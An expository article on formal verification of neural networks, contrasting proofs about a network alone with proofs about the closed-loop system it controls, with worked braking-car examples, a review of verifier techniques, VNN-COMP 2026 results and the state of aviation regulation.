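# Verifying a neural network alone and verifying the whole system around it

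## Networks, loops and what a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a stated requirement. A proof covers every case in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody ran. Such proofs are hard to get for neural networks because nobody writes a network's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs look right on examples, and the designers' requirement is not stated anywhere in the result.

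A proof about a neural network can cover the network alone or the whole system around it, including the machine it steers, the sensors that feed it and sometimes the people who work with it. Researchers hold separate contests for the two. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the contest for networks alone, which has run every year since 2020. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover the contest for machines controlled by a network and describe the two contests as complementary.

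### The network as a function

A trained network taken by itself, the neural component, is a function. Numbers go in, numbers come out, and in exact arithmetic the same input always gives the same output. Call the function N. The simplest kind, a feed-forward network, computes N in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function μ to the sum. In the notation of Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, neuron j of layer i computes

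y_i(j) = μ( Σ_k W_i(j,k) · y_{i−1}(k) + b_i(j) ).

A common choice of μ is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training has already fixed every weight W and bias b, so the network is fully known and deterministic. Verifying it is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so v neurons can split the inputs into as many as 2^v regions, with a different linear formula on each.

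An input-output property, also known as an open-loop property, is a statement about one run of the network:

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y.

X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs for those inputs. The best-known example is adversarial robustness, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes in this form. For a picture c and a small number ε, X contains every picture that differs from c by at most ε, and Y contains every output that gives the same label as c. A proof then shows that no change to c of at most ε changes its label. Other pictures need their own proofs, and the formula does not cover what happens after the network outputs a label.

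### The loop around the network

Often a great deal happens afterwards. When a network acts as a controller, its output is a command to some physical or software process, which control engineers call the plant: an aircraft, a car, a chemical reactor. The command changes the plant, a sensor measures the plant's new condition, and the measurement becomes the network's next input. This arrangement is a closed loop. In symbols, with x(k) for the state of the plant at step k,

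x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k))).

The state is the list of numbers, such as position and speed, that the model needs to predict what comes next. The function f describes what the plant does during one control period. Real plants move continuously while the controller acts at intervals, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) models them that way, with each command held constant until the next. The formula also assumes the network sees the true state. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) puts a perception block between the plant and the network, where sensor noise disturbs the state, so N receives an observation instead of x(k).

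A system property is a statement about the closed loop over time. To state one, choose a set I of allowed starting states and a set A of unsafe states, and follow all the starting states at once:

R(0) = I, and R(k+1) = { f(x, N(x)) : x in R(k) }.

The reachable set R(k) contains every state the loop can be in at step k, from any allowed start. The loop is safe if R(k) shares no state with A, the set of states to avoid, for every k up to the chosen time limit. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call a system safe only if every trajectory also enters a goal set at some point. This excludes a car that avoids collisions by never moving.

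In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car that follows another car. Both cars start at around 30 m/s, some 80 to 100 m apart, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The property to prove is that for the next 5 s the gap stays above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the following car's speed. The network runs every 0.1 s, so a proof has to cover 50 successive runs, each starting from the state the cars reached after the previous one.

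### What a verifier can answer

Computing R(k) exactly is usually infeasible, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that certainly contains R(k). If this larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does R(k), which proves safety. If it does contain an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because that state may lie outside R(k). In a loop, the approximation error also tends to grow from step to step. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that running a controller more often usually improves the control but shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe, because the error can build up over more steps.

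The same problem appears in a network small enough to check by hand. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and let the output be their sum. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Bound propagation, which passes guaranteed limits through the network layer by layer, finds that each neuron lies between 0 and 1 and concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. Splitting the input range at x = 0 fixes this, because one of the neurons stays at 0 on each half and the upper limit drops to 1. Verifiers that use branch and bound keep splitting until they prove every case or find a counterexample.

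A verifier can therefore return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true". Over-approximation keeps a verifier sound, but it means the verifier sometimes returns "unknown". Falsifying a property means showing that it fails by producing a concrete counterexample, either an input in X whose output falls outside Y or a starting state from which the loop reaches A.

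"Complete" is used less consistently. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. They point out that this definition includes a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none, even though such a search proves nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reproduces a description of the verifier PyRAT that gives a more useful definition, in which a complete verifier settles every question put to it, true or false, given enough time. Soundness matters far more than completeness, and the scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

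The two kinds of property also differ in whether a complete verifier can exist. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) recounts that verifying a single run of a ReLU network is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the input and output sets. Complete verifiers therefore exist for this problem, but in the worst case every known one takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. For a loop that may run forever, the same paper shows how to build a two-counter machine, a simple model of a general computer, from a network and a plant. Whether such a machine ever reaches a given state is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every instance, even with unlimited time.

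### A car that keeps the rule and crashes

Simple arithmetic with a braking car shows that answering either of the two formal questions does not settle the other.

A car can brake at up to 8 m/s². Every 0.1 s, a network N receives the car's speed v and its distance d to an obstacle ahead, and sets the braking deceleration N(d, v). The designers gave the network one rule, which is to brake fully when the obstacle is less than 20 m away. As an input-output property, this is "for all (d, v) with d < 20, N(d, v) = 8". The system property is that the car stops before d reaches 0.

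Suppose a sound verifier has proved the rule, and the car approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 · 8) = v²/16 metres, so the car needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop. The network brakes fully at its first reading below 20 m, as the rule requires, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Readings come 2 m apart at this speed, so braking may begin only at 18 m, in which case the car hits at more than 10 m/s.

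At 10 m/s, the car can stop in time even if the network breaks the rule. Suppose the network fails to brake at the first reading below 20 m, when the obstacle is at least 19 m away. The car travels 1 m before the next reading, when the network brakes. Stopping takes 100/16 = 6.25 m, so the car stops more than 11 m from the obstacle. It would still have stopped in time if the network had failed to brake at twelve readings in a row.

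In the fast car, the input-output property holds but the system property fails, and the reverse is true in the slow car. The outcome depends on the stopping distance, a property of the plant that the rule leaves out. With these brakes, the 20 m rule is sufficient for any approach that starts more than 20 m away at up to about 17 m/s.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, turned this kind of reasoning into a search method and tried it on a simulated emergency brake with a camera. They analyse the system once as if the image classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong. Some situations end badly even with a perfect classifier, like the fast car above, and others end well even with one that is always wrong. A classifier's mistakes can change the outcome only in the remaining situations,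 which they call the region of uncertainty, so the method concentrates its search there. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on highly automated driving, uses safety engineers' terms for the distinction, with "error" meaning a malfunction of the network and "failure" a malfunction of the whole vehicle. In these terms, the slow car had an error without a failure, and the fast car had a failure without an error, at least by the rule its designers wrote.

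A better rule is easy to find in this case. Consider all states in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance, d > v²/16. Under full braking the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car in this set stays in it until it stops. Now suppose the car never speeds up, and brakes fully whenever one more step at its present speed might take it out of the set, that is, whenever d ≤ v²/16 + 0.1v (27 m at 20 m/s). Then a car that starts in the set never leaves it. A set that the closed loop can never leave once inside is called an invariant. This one guarantees safety for all time, whereas a reachable set computed over 5 s guarantees it only for those 5 s.

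The new braking rule can also serve as one half of a contract, which states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Here the network may assume correct readings of d and v, and it guarantees full braking whenever d ≤ v²/16 + 0.1v. That guarantee is an input-output property, so a verifier for networks can check it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves a general result of this type, in which a sound verifier's result about the network alone is enough to establish that the loop is safe over any number of steps. The same inequality could instead go into a guard, a simple, verified mechanism that checks or overrides the network's output while the system runs. A few lines of code would check the inequality at every step and apply the brakes whenever it held, regardless of the network's output.

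### Four positions

Researchers disagree about what to prove. Some favor proving input-output properties of the network and leaving the rest of the system to other methods. Others favor proving system properties directly, by over-approximating the set of states that the closed loop, including the network, can reach. Of two intermediate positions, one is to use contracts and invariants to turn a proof about the network into a proof about the loop. The other is to leave the network unverified and prove only that a guard around it keeps the system safe.

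These positions differ on how much a correct network contributes to a safe system, outside an example built to make the point, and on how much of the system a proof can cover. Cameras are hard to cover because, as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note, there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system may encounter. People are hard to cover because f would have to include what a pilot or driver does with the network's advice. Also, f and N are both models, while the real machine has worn brakes and rounds its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that a deployed network can behave differently from the one in the proof.

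The remaining disputes concern agents, which are language models with tools, memory and permissions that take actions over many steps. An agent also works in a closed loop, since its actions change the files, web pages and messages it receives next. But it usually works in an open environment, meaning that nobody can list the possible states and responses of its surroundings in advance, so nobody can write down f. It is an open question what a proof about the language model alone would then establish about the agent, and which properties of an agent and its surroundings allow a proof at all.

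## The case for verifying the network alone

To check an input-output property, a verifier needs only the network N, the input set X and the output set Y, all of which fit in files. Nobody has to model an aircraft, estimate sensor noise or predict what a pilot will do, which removes those sources of error. Engineers who disagree about the rest of the system can still agree on whether N maps X into Y.

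A proof about the network alone also remains valid when the rest of the system changes. In the braking example, engineers would have to redo a proof about the loop whenever the car got new brakes or a slower sensor. A proof that N(d, v) = 8 for every d below 20 holds in any car, because it depends only on the network. The engineers of a new car still have to check that its sensors produce inputs from X and that they want the rule in that car. Retraining the network invalidates both kinds of proof.

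Verifiers can also handle much larger networks when they check the network alone. The car-following controller from ARCH-COMP has roughly 2,000 parameters, whereas verifiers in the 2026 contest for networks alone proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million. A proof about the whole loop has to account for the network at every control step, rather than once as in a proof about a single run, which leaves the verifier less time to tighten the result.

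### Exact solving

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017, and later work on exact verification followed its approach. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. One property they checked requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

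Reluplex looks for a counterexample. It gives every neuron two variables, s for the sum going in and t for the value coming out. The weights supply linear equations linking these variables, X supplies limits on the inputs, and the negation of the property supplies a condition on the outputs. Only the rule t = max(0, s) is not linear. Reluplex first ignores this rule and solves the linear constraints with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems. If the solution obeys the rule at every neuron, it is a counterexample. Otherwise Reluplex picks a neuron that breaks the rule, changes s or t so that they agree, and uses the simplex method to repair the rest. When the same neuron keeps breaking the rule, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with s ≥ 0 and t = s, and another with s ≤ 0 and t = 0. If no case has a solution, the property holds.

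Each split can double the work. One of the contest's benchmarks, which Ladner and colleagues describe, makes it easy to see why the problem is NP-complete. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, so one ReLU neuron is enough for each clause. Adding up the clauses shows whether all of them hold. A few more neurons catch fractional inputs, for instance by computing a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The finished network has a counterexample exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The problem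 is also no harder than 3-SAT: once somebody states which neurons are on and which are off, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can check those quickly.

The worst case is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify the networks people train. In the Reluplex era, verifying a property of ACAS Xu took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In a 2026 contest, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the contest's winner usually needed about two seconds. Four verifiers also solved all 100 of the 3-SAT networks, though these have at most 100 variables, a size that ordinary 3-SAT solvers handle easily.

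### Bounds and branches

Most of the speed came from replacing exact solving with bounds that are quick to compute, and splitting only where those bounds are too loose. Interval bounds are the quickest. The largest possible sum going into a neuron uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. The smallest sum uses the opposite limits, and the ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. That is why the small network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) got the loose range [0, 2] on [−1, 1].

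Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formulas for longer. Suppose the sum s going into a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Two straight lines then enclose the ReLU:

αs ≤ max(0, s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the small network, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for one neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the other. They add up to 1 because x cancels. The lower lines add up to 0 if both neurons use the same α. Linear bounds thus recover the exact range [0, 1] without splitting. A poor choice of α would give a worse lower limit, so α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training tunes weights.

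Other networks still need a split. Let p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, x − 0.5), with x again between −1 and 1, and let the output be p − q. The output rises with x until it reaches 0.5 and then stays there. Interval bounds allow p to be 1 while q is 0, so they give an upper limit of 1. Linear bounds do better. The best slope for q is 1/2, and the limit becomes

(x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

Splitting on the neuron p gives two cases. If p is off, x is at most 0, so q is also off and the output is 0. If p is on, p equals x exactly, and using slope 1 for q bounds the output by x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output is therefore at most 0.5 in both cases, which proves the true limit.

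Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. Splitting the range of an input works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. A picture has thousands, so verifiers split on neurons instead. α,β-CROWN adds each assumption that a neuron is on or off to the bound formula with a multiplier β, which it tunes together with α. It processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from 3-SAT solvers to record which combinations of on and off it has ruled out, so that it never tries them again. In a ReLU network, every neuron is eventually on, off or settled by its bounds, so in exact arithmetic the splitting must end with a proof or a counterexample.

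Verifiers usually look for a counterexample first, by repeatedly nudging an input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. The 2026 contest included a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, that runs this search and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, but found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, so splitting matters mainly for proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of splitting, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the properties that simple linear bounds could already prove.

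### The 2026 competition

An instance at VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 contest had 3,618 instances and 553 networks across 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, which fewer teams had voted for.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and penalise whichever tool is wrong. A false proof that no other tool refutes earns the same 10 points as a real one. On each benchmark, the best tool's points count as 100 and the other tools' points are scaled in proportion, so a perfect score on the regular track is 2,400.

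α,β-CROWN won with 2,344, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814), NeuralSAT (1,726) and NNV (1,150). It had also won in 2025, when, as Kaulen and colleagues report, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third in a field of seven. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. It left 208 without an answer and got one wrong.

| Regular benchmark | Instances | Proved | Falsified | Unsolved | Wrong |
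|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training (photographs) | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
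| cGAN (image generation) | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor camera) | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| ml4acopf (power grid) | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 60 | 14 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| The other 13 benchmarks together | 2,166 | 1,298 | 868 | 0 | 0 |

*Results of α,β-CROWN on the regular track, from Ladner and colleagues.*

The 138-million-parameter network, VGG-16, is among the 13 that α,β-CROWN solved completely. It is a well-known image classifier that takes 150,528 numbers as input. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, which range from a change to one pixel to a change to all of them. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Yet α,β-CROWN left 28 instances unsolved on the CORA networks, which have about a million parameters or fewer. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of neurons that could be either on or off somewhere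 in X matters at least as much, and a small enough X fixes most of them on or off even in a huge network.

Vibecheck, in second place, is largely the work of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used it to build the verifier in two months, combining known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver they describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck solved 3,108 regular instances with no wrong answers. Their group's older, hand-written tool, nnenum, solved 1,378 and got 58 wrong. It evidently takes much less effort than before to build a competitive verifier. Whether to trust one is a separate problem, because a contest tests only the verifier's own code.

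Other tools did worse on that test. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong answers, many of them due to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The remaining tools had 180 in total, including missing or invalid counterexamples. Of these, 140 came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers. NeuralSAT solved 89% of that benchmark but scored 0 because the penalties for its 86 wrong answers exceeded the points it had earned.

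Some false proofs probably went unnoticed. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its author acknowledges that its "proofs" are unsound, yet it earned full marks on two benchmarks. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. The designers of that benchmark had filtered out the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is weak evidence that anyone can verify even these transformers, which have only two or three layers. Rounding also makes some results ambiguous. On a cruise-control benchmark in the extended track, α,β-CROWN proved at least one property that Vibecheck falsified, and both earned full points because the rules allow tiny numerical discrepancies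 in a counterexample. The organisers eventually want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### What the specifications are about

About two thirds of the regular instances concern robustness, either to changes to a picture or to rewordings of a sentence. The changes to pictures are often very small. The vision-transformer benchmark lets each colour value change by 1/255, one step on the usual scale. MetaRoom simulates a robot's camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

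Training a network to withstand larger input changes lowers its accuracy, and its robustness can be proved for fewer pictures. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers by methods designed to make proofs easier. The best classifier at a radius of 2/255 labels 84% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. At 8/255, a network of the same design labels 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

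The sentence benchmark, safeNLP, is closer to a rule that somebody might want to enforce. One of its two networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The designers rewrote each question in many ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains the results. The property to prove is that the network recognises every point in the box. Across both networks, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and falsified 662. The failures are hard to interpret because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

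Most of the other benchmarks have numerical inputs with a physical or practical meaning. The power-grid networks must respect limits on voltage and generation. Networks that estimate the size of a database query's result should give larger estimates for larger inputs. Two benchmarks encode the stability or safety of a whole control loop as a question about one network.

Until 2026, the contest's specification language made such properties hard to express. VNN-LIB 1.0 could describe only one run of one network with a single input and a single output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted different versions of it, and no way to state what kind of numbers a property refers to. Benchmark designers worked around the limits by changing the networks. One team built the power-grid equations into the network, and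 another replaced a tree of small networks with a single large one. Roy and colleagues point out that when models are merged in this way, the verifier checks a different file from the one that runs in practice.

Version 2.0 allows several networks, repeated runs of the same network, and conditions on hidden layers. It can therefore express monotonicity, which compares two runs and requires that N(x) ≤ N(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. All the regular benchmarks in 2026 had a version in the new language. One extended benchmark used it for 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks, all of which were false. Such a result can mean that the networks are faulty, or that nobody should have expected them to be monotonic.

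### The shortage of useful specifications

That ambiguity leads to the main objection to verifying networks alone, which is that few useful input-output specifications exist. People train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. If somebody could, that definition would replace the network. Robustness checks avoid this problem by taking the correct answer from a labelled picture, but they leave out unlabelled pictures, on which a network can give a wrong answer that stays the same under small changes to the picture. On this view, the contest measures progress on the questions that are easy to write down, and a better specification language does not help people who have no specification to write.

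There is a good case for verifying a network alone when its inputs are few and meaningful. ACAS Xu has five inputs, all physical quantities, and engineers can state what a sensible advisory is across large regions of the input space. The aerospace company Collins contributed a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. The properties to be verified cover robustness to sensor errors of up to 40%, the direction the estimate should move as readings change, and the range it should stay in under given conditions. Seven verifiers solved all 62 instances, proving that the property held in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17. Collins calls such checks a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions.

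The answer is weaker for cameras. Some benchmarks replace the pixels with a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, so that X becomes a range of distances. The proof then covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. A defender can also argue that robustness is a necessary condition, because something is wrong if an invisible change to a picture flips the answer, whatever the full specification would have been. This is a fair reason to use robustness to filter out bad networks, but a network that passes may still be bad.

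### Aviation's rules for learned components

Written requirements for a network are most likely to appear in aviation, because regulators use such requirements to decide whether to approve aircraft equipment. At the end of 2026, the rules for learned components are still unfinished.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning at the lower two of its three levels of AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the levels as assistance to humans, collaboration between humans and AI, and advanced automation. The guidance does not cover the highest level, which would include a network that flies an aircraft without human involvement.

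EASA sets out a process called learning assurance for the component itself. Developers first set the requirements and the architecture. They then manage the training data, control and validate the training, and verify the result. After converting the trained model into the form that will run on board, they verify it again. They must also define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component may operate. That domain translates almost directly into a verifier's input set X for a component like ACAS Xu, but for a camera, developers still have to translate a condition such as "daylight, no fog" into a set of images. Proofs about the network could serve as evidence in both verification steps, but EASA's framework also covers human factors and the system's remaining risks, which such proofs cannot address.

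Binding rules are coming. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a further proposal in 2026 would apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards those field-specific requirements in September 2026.

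The industry's own standard is also late. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and the engineering association SAE International has worked on it since 2019, as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the expected publication date. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. The same group plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many neural controllers.

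## The case for verifying the closed loop

A network's output does harm only through the plant, the physical system it controls, such as when a car hits something or an aircraft leaves its safe range. People who want to verify the closed loop therefore conclude that a safety proof should be about the plant's states. Sasaki and colleagues observe that most verification research still deals with networks in isolation, and they call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge.

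Verifying the closed loop also helps when input-output specifications are scarce, because nobody has to say what the network should output. The properties in ARCH-COMP concern distances, speeds and angles, which engineers already set limits on. The car-following property requires only a minimum gap between the cars, so any network that keeps the gap passes, whatever accelerations it outputs. Analyzing the loop would also have given the right answer for both braking cars, where checking the rule alone gave the wrong one.

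In return, somebody has to supply the plant's equations, and the verifier has to follow the plant and the network together through many runs.

### Forward reachability, one control period at a time

Forward reachability analysis begins with the set of allowed starting states. The verifier bounds the network's output over this set, then uses the plant's equations to compute which states the possible commands could lead to after one control period. It encloses those states in a shape simple enough to store, checks whether that shape overlaps the unsafe states, and repeats the process with the shape as the new starting set.

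Everett and colleagues worked this out for plants with linear equations. Bound propagation gives two linear formulas in the state, one that never exceeds the network's output and one that never falls below it. Putting these into the plant's equations gives linear limits on the next state, and the largest and smallest values of those limits over a box are easy to compute. The calculation assumes the worst-case sensor noise and disturbances. When they also split the starting set, the method gave bounds five times tighter than the best earlier method in 1/150 of the time.

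Real plants also move during the control period, so a car can hit an obstacle between two readings. For such plants, a verifier computes a tube that contains the state at every moment of the period and checks the whole tube.

### Why two correct analyses can give a useless answer

Engineers already had good tools for plants without networks, and they now have good verifiers for networks without plants. The obvious plan is to let each tool do its half of the work and pass ranges of numbers between them. A loop with one state variable is enough to show why this fails. Let

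x(k+1) = x(k) + u, with u = −0.5x(k),

and let x start anywhere between −1 and 1. The controller pushes the state halfway back to 0 at every step, so the true set shrinks by half each time.

A network verifier reports that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is exactly right. The plant tool adds this range to the range of x and concludes that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. That is also correct, but three times too wide. At each further step the computed set grows by half while the true one halves:

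| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True radius | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Radius from separate ranges | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

The ranges don't record which u belongs to which x. They allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, a push away from 0 that this controller never makes. A better network verifier would not help, since the range for u is already exact. Everett and colleagues therefore reject applying the extreme commands at every state.

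Linear bounds help because they preserve the relation between u and x. Suppose the controller is a network and the verifier can only show that u lies within 0.05 of −0.5x. The next state then lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, so a radius r becomes at most 0.5r + 0.05. This bound is 0.13 after five steps and levels off at 0.1. The error stays small because the loop halves the existing error at each step. In a loop that didn't shrink errors, an error of 0.05 per step would add up to 2.5 over 50 steps.

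In practice the error per step also grows as the sets widen. A wider set leaves more neurons that could be on or off, which loosens the bounds on the network and makes the next set wider still. Computed sets therefore tend to blow up rather than become slightly too large. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reports this for its own tool on a small four-rotor aircraft. Over five times the usual period, 42% of the runs ended in sets of infinite size. Splitting the starting sets reduced this to 24%.

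### Shapes that preserve dependencies

Most remedies keep more information about how the variables depend on each other. In the example, x can be written as s, where s stands for any number between −1 and 1. Then u = −0.5s and the next state is s − 0.5s = 0.5s, with no error. A zonotope extends this to many variables. It consists of a centre plus a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own symbol between −1 and 1, so two quantities that share a symbol stay linked.

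Zonotopes also handle rotation better than boxes do, because a zonotope can be rotated by rotating its vectors. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. A box around a rotated square has to be √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as it was, which is known as the wrapping effect.

The image of a set through a network is usually curved, and a zonotope cannot be. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the symbols. Their method replaces each neuron's activation function with a quadratic formula plus an interval for the error. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, one choice is

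(x + 1)²/4,

which is too high by at most 0.25 and never too low. An ordinary zonotope has to enclose the same ReLU between two parallel lines 0.5 apart, so the curve halves the uncertainty. The formulas get longer with every layer, however, and the tool has to shorten them from time to time, at the price of some extra error.

Star sets put linear constraints on the symbolic variables that describe a set. A verifier can use them to compute the exact image of a set through a ReLU network by splitting the set at every neuron that could be either active or inactive. In a closed loop, every piece can split again at the next control step. Kochdumper and colleagues recount that early tools had to merge the pieces into one large set to limit their number, and so lost much of the precision gained by splitting.

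Taylor models suit plants that move continuously. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. To build one for a short time step, the tool substitutes a rough formula for the motion into the plant's equations and integrates to get a better formula, then repeats this a few times. Next, it guesses an error interval and runs the same calculation with the error included. If the resulting interval fits inside the guess, the Taylor model contains the true motion. If not, the tool enlarges the guess and tries again.

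Even then, the bounds can become too loose when the Taylor model is passed to the network. Shen and Chou note that earlier tools typically turned the Taylor model into plain intervals before bounding the network, which is the mistake from the example above. Their tool also passes the linear part of the Taylor model through the network.

### Unrolling, splitting and working backwards

A verifier that simplifies the set of possible states after every step loses some precision each time, whatever the set's shape. It can instead write out the loop as one long computation, with a copy of the network and the plant for each step, and express the state at step 20 directly in terms of the starting state. Specialists call this symbolic reachability, and the step-by-step method concrete reachability. The symbolic method gives tighter limits, but the verifier has to analyze 20 copies of the network at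 once. Many tools run the concrete analysis first to get rough limits for every step, then use the symbolic one where those limits are too loose.

Splitting the starting set is the simplest remedy, and nearly every tool uses it. Smaller pieces leave fewer neurons undecided and make the plant's equations closer to linear within each piece. Everett and colleagues describe a version that first simulates random runs, then repeatedly halves the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states, to focus computation where the error is. But cutting each of 12 state variables into just four parts gives almost 17 million pieces.

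A verifier can also use backward reachability, which means computing the states that lead to a given target. Because disturbances can give one state several successors, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that *may* lead to the target from states that *must*. To prove that the loop avoids a danger, the verifier computes a set that includes every state that may lead there, even if it also includes others. A proof that the loop reaches a goal instead requires a set containing only states that must lead there, even if it omits some.

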